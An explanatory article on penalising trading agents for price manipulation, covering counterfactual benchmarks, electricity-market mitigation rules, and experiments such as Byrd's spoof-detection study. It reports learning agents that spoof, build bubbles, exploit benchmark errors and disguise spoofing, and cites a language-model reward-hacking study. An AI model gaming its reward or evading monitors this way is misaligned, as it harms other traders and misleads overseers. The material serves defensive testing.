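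Suppose a developer estimates volatility from the last 20 daily price changes, and one of them is 3.00. That change raises the estimate by about 18 per cent if the others are typically 1.00, but by only 3 per cent if they are typically 2.00. The developer can keep the agent's trades from affecting the estimate by using a period before the agent began trading, but the estimate will then be too low when the market becomes volatile for other reasons.

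### Moving the price through other traders

The agent can also get other traders to move the price for it. A benchmark that subtracts only the direct impact of the agent's orders treats the other traders' orders as if they would have arrived anyway. An agent that learns which of its orders other traders follow can then move the price a long way with little penalty.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which learning agents profit in this way. Its positive-feedback investors buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs can trade against a mispricing but have limited means, and a few informed speculators receive information about the asset's value. According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the speculators can profit by trading aggressively together to create a bubble, then unwinding their positions together.

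This is difficult to coordinate. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has a reason to abandon the plan, and if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that didn't cooperate. The simulated speculators nevertheless learned to create and exploit bubbles when feedback trading was strong. They didn't communicate or share an intention to manipulate the market, but their learned strategies depended on whether the price had crossed certain levels.

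Goldstein explains that the result depends on the kind of learning. In basic Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each action in each situation, and updates it after every result. Speculators of this kind only react to past outcomes, and did not produce the bubble pattern. The researchers then added a planning component that helps the algorithm anticipate how its actions will affect later situations. When the asset's value rose, the planning speculators pushed the price above the new value, then sold as it fell back. They profited at the expense of the investors who had followed the price.

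Goldstein argues that these experiments are credible evidence about real markets because an algorithm doesn't distinguish a laboratory from a market. That may be true of the speculators, but the outcome also depends on the positive-feedback investors, whose behaviour the researchers specified. Real investors might stop following the price after losing money several times. The Wharton School nonetheless presented the findings as a warning about real markets in an October 2026 article, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

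A more careful benchmark may not solve the problem when several agents act together. Suppose that followers add 0.24 to a price once it has risen by at least 0.10. Four agents each raise the price by 0.04, or 0.16 together, so the followers buy and the total rise is 0.40. If a developer reruns the market without one agent, the other three still raise the price by 0.12 and the followers still buy, so the measured gap for each agent is only 0.04. The four gaps add up to 0.16, and no agent is penalised for the other 0.24.

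With three agents, removing any one of them leaves a rise of 0.08, which is too small to attract the followers, so each agent has a gap of 0.28. If one firm owns all the agents, it can rerun the market with all of them removed and measure their combined effect. If different firms own them, no single firm can do this, even in a simulator, without a good model of its competitors' agents.

This kind of manipulation should appear in price records as a rise that continues after the agent stops buying, followed by sales from the agent while others are still buying. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* derives conditions under which learning agents amplify positive-feedback traders, and shows that a regulator needs a statistic that reflects the order in which price changes occur. One such statistic is the variance ratio, which for two-minute periods is the variance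 of two-minute price changes divided by twice the variance of one-minute changes. It equals 1 if successive one-minute changes are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.2, as it might be when people follow a trend, the ratio is 1.2, but this doesn't show who started the trend.

To calculate the penalty, the developer can estimate price impact from randomised orders. This estimate also includes other traders' reactions. If the developer uses a simulator, the simulated traders should include some that follow trends and some that trade by fixed rules.

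Nicolai and Risteska provide a test of how dangerous rule-based traders are that needs only the traders' published rule and an estimate of price impact. In their main example, which has a single asset, volatility-controlled funds could safely hold up to about a sixth of the asset's daily trading volume. When the funds held a full day's volume, the market failed the test in about two-thirds of simulated conditions. In those conditions, a trader could profit from round trips that would have lost money without the funds' reactions.

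### Profitable round trips

Some round trips, trade sequences that begin and end with no holding, make money even if no other traders follow and the trader has no outside position. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) calls a round trip a price manipulation if its expected profit is positive. This definition covers only the trader's effect on the price and doesn't require the price to be artificial or the trader to intend to make it so.

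They also studied quasi-arbitrage, in which a trader can increase both the expected profit and the expected profit per unit of risk without limit. They proved that ruling this out requires permanent impact to be proportional to order size if it follows the same rule at all times, but temporary impact can take other forms. The square-root law alone is therefore not evidence that round trips are profitable, since much of the impact it describes may be temporary.

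Tsaknaki and colleagues chose a market in which permanent impact is far from proportional to trade size. When the agent trades v units, the price permanently rises by 0.0001 × v^0.1 for a purchase or falls by the same amount for a sale. The agent also pays a temporary cost of 0.0003 × v per unit. It can trade up to 15 units in each of 21 steps.

In a market like this, many small purchases raise the price far more than one large sale lowers it. For example, suppose the agent buys 0.05 units in each of the first 20 steps. Each purchase raises the price by about 0.000074, so the total rise is 0.00148. Including the temporary cost, the agent pays on average 0.00072 above the starting price. It then sells the whole unit for 0.00118 above the starting price, making a profit of about 0.00046. The sale lowers the price by only 0.0001 afterwards, so the price stays about 0.0014 above where it started.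 If permanent impact were 0.0001 × v instead, the same trades would lose about 0.00026.

The learning agent in the experiment had no access to these formulas. It observed only the time, its holding and the current price. One neural network chose its trades and another estimated the reward that would follow. After 500 practice episodes, the agent had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last step.

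For comparison, Tsaknaki and colleagues gave another method the correct form of the impact formulas but not their three parameters. The method estimated the parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders, and an optimiser then calculated the most profitable round trip. They repeated the estimation 100 times because the results varied so much. They also calculated strategies using the true parameters, including one limited to a single buying speed and a single selling speed. The table gives each method's average profit on new simulated runs, in ten-thousandths.

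| Method | High volatility (0.0168) | Intermediate (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Fitted model, 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Fitted model, 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| True parameters, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| True parameters, any speeds | 48 | 25 | 23 |

With the same amount of data, the agent did better than the fitted model at all three levels of volatility. At intermediate volatility, it also had a higher average profit than the model fitted to ten times as much data. That model did better than the agent only at low volatility, where it could estimate the parameters accurately. Over 1,000 runs, the agent's average profit was significantly different from zero at low and intermediate volatility, but not at high volatility. At intermediate volatility, the strategies that used the true parameters earned more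 on average, but their profits varied too much to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

The fitted model's large losses look like the optimiser's curse. With 500 orders, its estimate of the exponent was 0.99 at high volatility and 0.79 at intermediate volatility, but the true value was 0.1. Its estimates of the temporary cost were also very uncertain. The optimiser picked the round trip with the highest estimated profit, which was probably often one whose cost the model had underestimated. Such a mistake can be expensive, because the temporary cost of trading 15 units in a single step is 0.0675, about 14 times the average profit of the best strategy in the table.

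The agent's success is less impressive than it looks in the table, because its reward favoured the strategy it learned. The reward at each step was the price multiplied by the quantity bought, minus the temporary cost, so it encouraged the agent to buy whenever the price was positive. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this is why the agent bought first, and when they reversed the sign of the first term, it sold first instead. Selling first and buying back later is equally profitable in this market, so the direction doesn't matter. But the reward for buying and the requirement to finish with no holding together gave the agent most of the strategy.

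A gap penalty could easily miss these trades. If the benchmark assumes that permanent impact is proportional to order size, the estimated impacts of the purchases and the sale cancel, so the measured gap at the end is zero. The true gap in the example above is still about 0.0014. The signed penalty doesn't help either, because the agent has no outside position. The developer should look in the trading records for many small trades in one direction, a few large ones in the other, and a price that doesn't return to its starting level.

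The developer can also have the agent start its round trips at random times, when it has no useful information about where the price is going. These trades should lose money on average, so a consistent profit would suggest that the agent is exploiting its own impact. However, at intermediate volatility, the learning agent's profits averaged 5 ten-thousandths with a standard deviation of 77, so a developer would need between one and two thousand runs to detect them reliably. Checking the training simulator's impact formulas is easier and should come first. If permanent impact in the simulator is fixed over time but not proportional to order size, an agent may learn round trips that are profitable there but wouldn't work on a real exchange.

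Tsaknaki and colleagues did not test a gap penalty, but their results suggest that an agent may learn the market's response more accurately than the benchmark estimates it. A benchmark that subtracts estimated impact relies on the same kind of fitted formula that performed worse than the learning agent when both had the same amount of data. The agent's task is also easier, because it only needs to find one profitable pattern, while the benchmark has to be accurate for every pattern the agent might try.

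The comparison may be unfair to the developer, who can often use data from all the firm's trading, and the model with more data won when volatility was low. Inside a simulator, the developer can avoid the problem altogether with shared-noise replay. On a real exchange, an agent that keeps learning could gradually discover where the benchmark is wrong.

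## What electricity markets show about automatic price comparisons

Six US electricity market operators have a rule that compares the market price with a computed counterfactual price and overrides a seller's offer if the difference is too large. *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025) reports that New York's operator introduced its version in 1999 and that others followed after the California crisis of 2000, when manipulation raised prices by up to 500 per cent. The rules target market power, meaning a seller's ability to raise prices profitably above the competitive level, and the operator doesn't have to prove intent.

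### How the auction sets the price

Each generator offers quantities of electricity at stated prices, in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh). The grid operator accepts offers from cheapest to most expensive until it has enough to meet demand. The last offer it needs sets the price, and every accepted generator receives that price, even if it asked for less. When a power line is full, cheap electricity can't reach the area beyond it, so the operator calculates a separate price for each point on the grid. It holds one auction the day before delivery and another in real time.

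Suppose demand is 900 megawatts for an hour, no transmission line is full, and three generators make offers. Each generator has a reference level, which is the operator's estimate of what that generator would offer in a competitive market.

| Generator | Capacity offered | Reference level | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 MW | $20 | $20 |
| B | 300 MW | $35 | $35 |
| C | 200 MW | $60 | $180 |

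A and B supply 800 megawatts, so the operator needs 100 from C and the price is $180. If C had offered its electricity at $60, the price would have been $60.

### The conduct and impact tests

The tests for six north-eastern states appear in ISO New England's *Market Rule 1, Appendix A, Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025). In the real-time market, the operator's software applies them in four steps:

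1. It checks whether the seller is pivotal, meaning that the others could not meet demand and the reserve requirement without it. Offers in the example exceed demand by 100 megawatts and C offers 200, so C is pivotal. (So are A and B, but their offers equal their reference levels.)
2. In the conduct test, it compares the offer with the reference level. A pivotal seller may exceed that level by 300 per cent or $100, whichever is lower, so C's limit is $160 and its offer of $180 fails.
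3. In the impact test, it solves the market twice, first with the offers as submitted and then with the reference level in place of every offer that failed the conduct test. The two prices are $180 and $60. The difference of $120 exceeds the threshold, which is 200 per cent or $100, whichever is lower.
4. It replaces C's offer with the reference level, and the price becomes $60.

The replacement also covers C's start-up charges and lasts until C has gone a full hour without being pivotal. The thresholds are tighter where competition is weaker.

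| Situation in New England | Conduct test: excess over reference level | Impact test: rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal seller | 300% or $100 | 200% or $100 |
| Generator behind a full power line | 50% or $25 | 50% or $25 |
| Generator running on the operator's direct instruction | 10% | none |
| Generator running for local reliability | 10% of the cost of running at minimum output | none |

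The last two categories have no impact test because they mostly affect side payments to the generator rather than the market price, as the *2025 State of the Market Report* by ISO New England's External Market Monitor explains.

In New York, NYISO (2010) set the same conduct threshold of 300 per cent or $100 for generators outside congested areas. Inside them, the amount by which an offer may exceed the reference level depends on how often the area is congested:

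tolerance = 2% × average price × 8,760 ÷ congested hours in the year

Fusar Bassini and colleagues give the example of New York's Capital area, which had 187 congested hours in 2018 and an average price of $37.98, so the tolerance was $35.58. With 1,000 congested hours, it would have been $6.65. A seller that raised the price by the full tolerance in every congested hour would add 2 per cent to the average price over the year's 8,760 hours. The formula limits the total distortion over the year, so a seller that can often raise prices gets a smaller allowance each time.

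The impact test compares the actual price with the price that would have resulted if C had taken part harmlessly. This baseline is like the hedging schedule in the stock example. A comparison with the no-trade price would suggest that C's offer of $180 had lowered the price, because without C the operator would be 100 megawatts short and the price would be higher still. The test also replaces all the failed offers at once, which avoids the problem of the four trading agents, whose individual gaps added up to less than half of their joint effect. But an offer just inside the conduct limit stays in both runs, so the test doesn't detect the effect of several sellers who each stay just below the limit.

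As with any threshold, C can also profit by staying within the limit. If it offers $160, it passes the conduct test, the price is $160, and it earns $10,000 an hour above its costs on the 100 megawatts it sells. If it asks for more and fails both tests, it loses the whole $10,000, because the operator replaces its offer with $60. If the operator cut the offer only to $160, C would lose nothing by trying $180.

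A firm that owned both A and C would gain another $50,000 an hour from the higher price on A's output, so that output acts much like an outside position. Contracts can have the opposite effect. According to the External Market Monitor, a supplier that has sold more electricity in advance than it is producing benefits from a low real-time price. The thresholds in the table do not depend on what the seller stands to gain.

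A market operator that solves the market twice must still decide how large a price difference should count. In its day-ahead market for reserves, ISO New England also reruns the auction with benchmark levels in place of the offers that failed the conduct test. The impact threshold is 150 per cent of the median margin that the conduct test allows in that hour, so it can become very small. After observing "unintended outcomes" in that market, ISO New England proposed a minimum threshold of $3.

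### Where reference levels come from

For a gas-fired generator, the cost-based reference level is

fuel needed per MWh × fuel price + emissions per MWh × permit price + variable maintenance + opportunity cost

Suppose C burns 8 units of gas per megawatt-hour at $6 a unit, pays $8 for emission permits and spends $4 on maintenance. With no opportunity cost, its reference level is $60. The generator must document these costs. It may report a higher fuel price than the operator's figure, but the operator also makes its own estimate and uses whichever is lower. If a report doesn't meet the requirements, the generator can lose the right to submit fuel prices for two months, or for six if it happens again within a year.

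In New England, the operator starts with the generator's own accepted offers from the previous 90 days instead of this calculation. It counts only days when the generator ran because its offer was cheap enough, adjusts the offers for changes in fuel prices, and takes the lower of their mean and median. If there is too little data, it uses the average market price during the cheapest quarter of the hours in which the generator ran. It switches to the cost-based figure whenever that is higher. A generator's past offers can therefore raise its reference level above its estimated cost but can't lower it below that cost, so the remaining error systematically favours the generator.

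A generator can exploit this by raising its offers on days when it isn't setting the price. If the market price is $100, C receives $100 whether it offers $60 or $90. Suppose C offers $90 on 60 per cent of the days it runs, choosing days when it expects the price to be above $90, and offers $60 on the rest. Its mean accepted offer is $78 and its median is $90, so its reference level rises to $78, the lower of the two. The next time C is pivotal, it can offer $178 instead of $160. Raising its offers on only 40 per cent of days would not have changed the reference level, because the median would still be $60.

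Economists call this reference creep. In an experiment published in 2011, Shawhan and colleagues found that bidders with enough market power had an incentive to do it. Adelowo and Bohland (2022) reviewed four operators' tariffs in *Redesigning Automated Market Power Mitigation in Electricity Markets* and found no measures to detect it or allow for it, although New England gets some protection from using the lower of the mean and median.

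Adelowo and Bohland tested other ways to estimate a generator's costs, using offers from the Spanish and Portuguese day-ahead market. They calculated each plant's cost from detailed engineering and fuel data, treated the result as the true cost, and compared it with estimates from four methods.

| Method | Average absolute error, € per MWh |
|---|---|
| The plant's own past accepted offers | 11.53 |
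| Costs that would make the firm's offers profit-maximising | 8.92 |
| Past offers, corrected for the cost of starting and changing output | 7.27 |
| The same correction, applied to a group of similar plants | 2.77 |

The second method infers a firm's cost from its behaviour, assuming that the firm responds as profitably as it can to its rivals' offers. It accounts for electricity the firm has already sold under contract, which is something like an outside position.

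Estimating costs for a whole group of similar plants was the most accurate method. It is also harder to manipulate, because a single plant has little influence on the group's estimate. Several firms would have to raise their offers together to shift it, unless one firm owned most of the plants in the group. In Adelowo and Bohland's simulation of the full mitigation procedure with these estimates, total welfare rose considerably and buyers gained at suppliers' expense. Suppliers still made a surplus overall, and Adelowo and Bohland point out that better estimates also protect suppliers from having honest offers overridden.

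The engineering calculation works less well for some plants. The External Market Monitor lists batteries and hydroelectric plants with limited water among the hardest cases, because almost their entire cost is the profit they give up by selling now instead of waiting for a higher price. Oil-fired plants have a similar problem in winter, when their owners may want to save fuel for a more expensive day. Setting the reference level too high lets these sellers inflate prices, while setting it too low may force them to sell below cost.

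### How sellers respond

The operator rarely overrides an offer. ISO New England's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026) lists overrides in 399 of the 1.9 million generator-hours (one generator for one hour) subject to the rules in 2025. Only 31 came from the test for pivotal sellers, although that test covers more than 60,000 generator-hours in an average year. The operator overrode 210 of 1,106 offers when generators ran on direct instruction, with a threshold of 10 per cent.

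A low count could mean that the market is competitive, that the rule deters high offers, or that the thresholds are too loose to matter. Some evidence supports the first explanation. ISO New England estimates that offers above cost raised real-time prices by 5.9 per cent in 2025, and it found no significant tendency for this markup to grow when spare capacity was scarce.

Fusar Bassini and colleagues looked for deterrence in offers from New England and New York in 2019. They used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. In New England, the cutoff depends on how much of demand and reserves the other sellers could cover. For C in the example, this ratio is 800 ÷ 900, or 0.89, and any seller with a ratio of 1 or less counts as pivotal. A seller at 0.99 has hardly more market power than one at 1.01, but only the first faces the conduct test. If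 the highest offers drop suddenly at the cutoff, the test is the likely cause. They estimated

highest offer = b₀ + b₁ × tested + b₂ × distance + b₃ × distance × tested + b₄ × reference level + b₅ × gas price + error

Distance is how far the seller is from the cutoff, and b₁ is the sudden change. For New York, a measure of congestion replaces the ratio.

Across all sellers in New England, the highest offers fell by $1.10 at the cutoff, with a standard error of $0.66. The estimate for New York was $0.96, with a standard error of about $2. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero. The 95 per cent range for New England runs from a fall of $2.39 to a rise of $0.19. Both changes are small compared with the margin of up to $100 by which the test allows pivotal sellers to exceed their reference levels.

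Some individual bidders did respond. Fusar Bassini and colleagues report in summary that 30 to 40 per cent of the analysed bidders in each market cut their highest offers by $4 to $10. Their detailed results support that share only for New England, where 24 to 26 of 74 bidders showed a significant change in the main estimates, with a median cut of $4 to $5. In New York, 10 to 17 of 75 bidders (13 to 23 per cent) showed a significant change, with a median cut of $9 to $10. About four bidders in each market would pass the 5 per cent significance test by chance. In one of the New York estimates, at least a quarter of the bidders with a significant change had raised their highest offers by $8.60 or more.

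The New England result is more convincing for other reasons too. The bidders that responded there were mostly larger firms, with a median capacity about 2.5 times that of the whole sample, and larger firms are more often pivotal. For New York, the researchers didn't know where the generators were, so they used average congestion across the whole market from the previous hour. Some of their market-wide estimates changed sign when they measured congestion differently.

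They conclude that the thresholds are probably too lax and that the low number of overridden offers is not a sign of deterrence. The second conclusion is less certain than they suggest. Sellers can't know exactly when they will be pivotal, so a cautious firm might stay below the limit all the time. Its offers would then show no drop at the cutoff even though the rule was deterring it. However, when Fusar Bassini and colleagues simulated the New England market with the actual offers from 2019, at least one pivotal seller failed the conduct test in 9.7 per cent of hours, which means many offers were above the limit. None of them changed the price enough to fail the impact test.

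They then repeated the simulation with stricter rules.

| Rule | Hours with overridden offers in 2019 | Average price cut in those hours | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current thresholds | 0 | – | – |
| Impact threshold of 150% or $50 | 5 | $23 | $1.7 million |
| Conduct threshold of 150% or $50 | 15 | $39 | $9.6 million |
| No test for pivotal sellers | 32 | $65 | $31.4 million |

Average prices over the year hardly changed, because all the affected hours were in November and December, when an unusually large amount of capacity was unavailable. This fits with the small average markup in 2025, since a loose threshold may matter for only a few hours a year. But the simulation kept every offer as it was in 2019, and real sellers would adjust to the new limits. If they reduced their offers to just below the stricter threshold, the operator would override fewer offers and buyers would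 gain less in those hours than the table suggests.

Earlier modelling is consistent with this. In an agent-based simulation by Entriken and Wan, the rule reduced prices when sellers would otherwise have bid up to the general price cap. But sellers who knew that the tests were active bid right up to the threshold, as C would at $160. In two experiments, human participants could manipulate the procedure, for example by inflating their reference levels. Fusar Bassini and colleagues suggest adding learning agents to future simulations.

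### From the auction to the order book

The operator's comparison is easier than a trading firm's partly because the operator has all the offers and wrote the procedure that sets the price. It can rerun the real auction with only one offer changed, whereas a trading firm can do this only in a simulated market. If a generator offers at its reference level, the measured gap is exactly zero, however much the weather or a broken power line has moved the price.

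The offers are also sealed, so C's rivals can't see its $180 offer before they submit their own. Within a single auction, it is reasonable to assume they would have made the same offers if C had asked for $60. That assumption fails in an order book, where other traders can react to an order within moments. Rivals can also react across repeated auctions, but more slowly. If B has learned that C usually asks for $160, B may raise its own offers, and the second solution of the auction will include B's higher offer unless that offer also fails the conduct test.

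The third advantage is that the operator can check a generator's costs against fuel prices, permits and engineering records. An offer to sell shares has no such cost behind it. It depends on what the seller thinks the shares are worth, which nobody can audit, and on how badly it needs to sell. Batteries make electricity markets more like share markets in this respect, because a battery's owner waits to sell on the basis of a forecast of future prices.

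The method should transfer best to settlement prices set by auction. An administrator that holds all the bids could replace a suspicious one and recalculate the price. But if participants see provisional prices and revise their bids, the recalculation would omit their reactions. The administrator would also need a reference level for each bidder, probably based on client orders or hedging requirements.

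In a continuous order book, the second price would have to come from one of the estimates or simulations described earlier, with all their errors. Some features of the electricity rules would still be useful. A developer could base an agent's permitted trades on the hedging of many similar dealers rather than on the agent's own history, as Adelowo and Bohland did with groups of plants. If the agent exceeded its limit, the developer could charge it for the whole difference from the harmless price, not just the part beyond the limit. Following New York's formula, the developer could also give the agent a smaller tolerance for each settlement price if it can influence many of them in a year.

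## Testing the penalised agent before it trades

Nobody can compare a benchmark with the no-trade price on a real exchange, so most of the testing has to happen in simulators, where shared-noise replay gives the true gap for every run. The tests that take the least effort should come first. The developer can score the benchmark alone, measure the penalties it gives fixed strategies, train agents with and without the penalty, and then repeat everything in a simulator with different rules.

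### Scoring the benchmark alone

The developer runs many scripted trades through the simulator, calculates the benchmark B the same way the reward does, and compares it with the actual no-trade price. The average error is the benchmark's bias. The developer needs a separate average for each type of trade, grouped by size, time of day, volatility and so on, because even when the overall bias is zero, the agent can learn to favour the trades whose gaps the benchmark understates.

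If the errors within one type have a standard deviation of 0.10, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias of 0.01 requires

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 780 pairs of runs

Fifty types of trade would need about 39,000 pairs, which take about two hours to simulate on 100 processors at 9 seconds for each simulated hour. Two or three types will appear biased by chance, so the developer should retest those with new seeds. Similarly, Thumm and Chen had adjusted their method while working with ABIDES runs 0 to 999, so they measured its predicted impact in a single evaluation on runs 1,000 to 1,999.

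Some benchmarks also give a range for the price, and the proportion of ranges that contain the actual price is called the coverage. A benchmark's 80 per cent ranges should have coverage of about 80 per cent. If the ranges are too narrow, a developer who sets a threshold at the edge of one will penalise the agent for ordinary noise. Thumm and Chen's ranges for the price after an order had coverage of 77 to 82 per cent in their own invented market, but 32 per cent in ABIDES, as mentioned earlier. Combining three separately trained copies of the network raised the ABIDES figure only to 35 per cent.

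Conformal recalibration corrects the ranges using runs where the developer knows the actual price. For each run, the developer calculates how far that price lies outside the range, counting the distance as negative if the price is inside. They then find the distance that 80 per cent of the runs do not exceed, and move both ends of every future range outwards by that amount. If the distance is 0.15, a range of 99.90 to 100.10 becomes 99.75 to 100.25.

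Thumm and Chen calibrated their ranges on 500 ABIDES runs and tested them on 500 others. Calibration raised coverage on the test runs from 31 to 82 per cent, but it left the typical range about 13 standard deviations wide, while the average measured impact was only 0.28. A penalty applied only outside such a range would hardly ever take effect.

The method guarantees coverage only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order. Training breaks this condition because the trained agent sends different orders from the scripted ones. The developer should therefore check coverage again on the trained agent's own orders. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all trades. If a tenth of the orders are large, and the ranges contain the price for 88 per cent of small orders but only 8 per cent of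 large ones, overall coverage is still 80 per cent. The ranges would be almost useless for an agent that switched to large orders. On a real exchange, the developer can calibrate only against prices that actually occurred, which doesn't show whether the ranges contain the no-trade price.

### What honest strategies pay

Next, the developer replaces the agent with fixed programs that trade honestly, and records the penalty each one receives. The programs should include a hedger, an informed buyer and a market maker, tested at several sizes and in both calm and volatile markets.

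Some of these charges will be too high even if the estimate is perfect. For example, the absolute penalty with c at 1,000,000 charges the hedger and the informed buyer 200,000 each for their purchases. To let an agent make such trades, the developer has to change the comparison price or the form of the penalty.

Testing the market maker can reveal a different problem. Suppose it buys from ten sellers and sells to ten buyers during the day, 5,000 shares at a time, and each of their orders would otherwise have moved the price by 0.02. The market maker keeps the price steady, and the close is the same as it would have been without it. A penalty on the gap between the actual and counterfactual closes is therefore zero. But a stepwise penalty, which compares each of the market maker's orders with doing nothing, counts 0.02 twenty times and comes to 400,000.

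The developer should also run a fixed manipulator to confirm that the penalty exceeds the manipulator's gain, and check that the honest programs make money before the penalty. If honest trading is unprofitable in the simulator, the true gap may be small after training only because the agent has stopped trading.

### Training with and without the penalty

The developer then trains three versions of the agent from the same starting policy. The first has no penalty, the second has a penalty based on the benchmark, and the third has one based on the exact no-trade price. The third shows whether the penalty would work without benchmark error. Each version needs several training runs because the results depend partly on chance.

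After training, the developer compares the true gap, the measured gap and the profit before the penalty. Both gaps should be signed so that a positive gap benefits the agent's outside position. If the penalty lowers the measured gap but not the true gap, the agent has learned to exploit the benchmark's errors.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for language models. The researchers trained a small model on scores from a larger one, and deliberately introduced a flaw by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a particular feature, such as praising itself. In six of the eight combinations of flaw and task, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell.

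The exploitation began as early as training step 68 in one combination and as late as step 478 in another, so a short test could have missed it. It never appeared in the other two combinations, perhaps because training was too short. On a set of medical questions, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1. Training on the clean scores instead raised it to 47.4.

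The developer of a trading agent could plant an error in the same way, for example by taking an exact benchmark and halving the measured gap for orders in the last minute. If the agent doesn't learn to trade in the last minute, the training may also be too short to reveal real errors.

### Changing the simulator

A benchmark fitted to one simulator has an advantage there, so the developer should repeat these tests in another simulator with different rules. Changing a few settings isn't enough. For instance, if price impact was proportional to order size in the first simulator, it could follow the square-root law in the second, and some of the traders could follow trends.

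Thumm and Chen tested their model in markets with features missing from its training, such as sudden jumps in the hidden order flow, prices that influenced later orders, and impact that levelled off for large orders. The average error in these markets was between −0.02 and +0.11, compared with −0.05 in the usual market. The same model's ranges had very poor coverage in ABIDES, so a developer has to test average error and coverage separately.

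The results in this table are invented. The agent has an outside position of 1,000,000 units, can buy up to 50,000 shares a day, and earns about 10,000 a day from honest trading. The developer fitted the benchmark to the first simulator and uses the signed penalty.

| Simulator | Penalty in training | True gap | Measured gap | Daily profit before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.20 | 0.19 | 205,000 |
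| First | Exact no-trade price | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10,000 |
| First | Benchmark | 0.03 | 0.01 | 40,000 |
| Second | None | 0.20 | 0.15 | 205,000 |
| Second | Exact no-trade price | 0.00 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Second | Benchmark | 0.16 | 0.02 | 167,000 |

In the first simulator, the benchmark removes most of the true gap. In the second, the measured gap falls from 0.15 to 0.02, but the true gap falls only from 0.20 to 0.16. The agent still manipulates the price and incurs a penalty of only about 20,000. The exact penalty works in the same simulator, so the benchmark causes the failure, rather than the form or size of the penalty.

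On a real exchange, the developer would see only the measured gap and might conclude that the penalty had worked. The developer would also learn little from the agent's profit, because the stock's ordinary movement of 1.56 a day changes the value of the outside position by about 1.56 million. The developer would therefore need about 750 days to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an extra 160,000 a day.

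If the developer improves the benchmark until it passes in the second simulator, they have fitted the benchmark to that simulator too. The next fair test needs a third simulator, preferably built by somebody who hasn't worked on the benchmark.

### An agent that learned not to spoof

The closest published experiment to this test is in *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), which used a learned detector to discourage an agent from spoofing. The agent traded in ABIDES with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders that compared the price with their own estimate of value, and 10 fast traders that predicted short-term price moves from the order book.

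To train the detector, Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, placed large buy orders just below the best bid, waited for other traders to raise the price, then sold its shares and cancelled the orders. Byrd simulated 1,160 market days, including 200 with the manipulative part of the program switched off, and divided every trader's activity into sequences of 20 actions. Of the roughly 2.6 million sequences, 3.2 per cent came from the spoofer. The detector was a neural network whose only inputs were whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was for buying or selling. In a test on about 520,000 other sequences, it missed one from the spoofer and raised 36 false alarms.

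Byrd then replaced the program with a Q-learning agent rewarded for profit. The agent could buy or sell immediately, place or update buy orders below the market price, cancel its orders, or do nothing. Without guidance, it learned to spoof. Byrd tested two ways of using the detector's score, Θ, which ranges from 0 to 1, to prevent this.

The first, reward shaping, reduces the reward when the agent closes a profitable position:

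new reward = original reward × (1 − Θ)

The other, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses its next action. The agent normally chooses at random, giving higher probabilities to actions with a higher estimated value, Q. With reranking, the probability of each action is proportional to

e^(Q × (1 − Θ))

Here Θ is the detector's score for the agent's last 19 actions followed by the action it is considering. A positive Q makes the agent less likely to take an action that would complete a spoofing pattern. The table gives average results for a simulated day, in dollars. The last column leaves out the order-book trader with the fastest connection.

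| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Profit per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Learning agent that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learning agent without guidance | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learning agent with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learning agent with action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

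Byrd concludes that both methods let the agent make a good profit without learning to spoof. The methods clearly helped, since other traders lost much less to the guided agents than to the unguided one. The guided agents also avoided the unguided agent's occasional enormous losses, which Byrd suspects came from spoofing orders that accidentally traded.

However, the order-book traders lost about 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the honest policy, and the guided agents earned about 40 times the honest profit. The guided agents may have found legitimate trades that the simple honest policy missed. They may also have misled other traders in ways the detector didn't recognise, or spoofed openly but rarely, which would still give a low average score. The results don't show which explanation is right, because Byrd judged the agents with the same detector that had guided them. Rerunning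 the market without an agent's orders, which ABIDES allows, would have shown how much those orders moved the price.

Another weakness of the reward formula is that it can reduce a profit to zero but, unlike a subtracted penalty, can't turn it into a loss. If each of the fixed spoofing policy's profits were multiplied by 1 − 0.842, the policy would still earn about 7,700 a day, or 15 times as much as the honest policy.

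Byrd acknowledges that guidance can prevent only the behaviour the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors. The concern is realistic. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulation in which a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making.

### Other experiments with penalties

Besides the fines for spoofing described earlier, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues modelled pinging, in which a fast trader places orders and cancels them almost instantly to find large hidden orders. When pinging cost the same as honest trading, it was among the best actions in every situation they considered. When they raised its cost from 1 to 4.91, only honest actions were optimal. In the spoofing model, they calculated the best actions directly from the model's rules, so no agent had to learn them by trial and error.

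Neither study tests a counterfactual benchmark, since Martínez-Miranda and colleagues penalised labelled actions and Byrd's detector does not take prices as input. The detector detects only a pattern of orders and cancellations, so it would not have flagged the Michigan manipulator's genuine trades.

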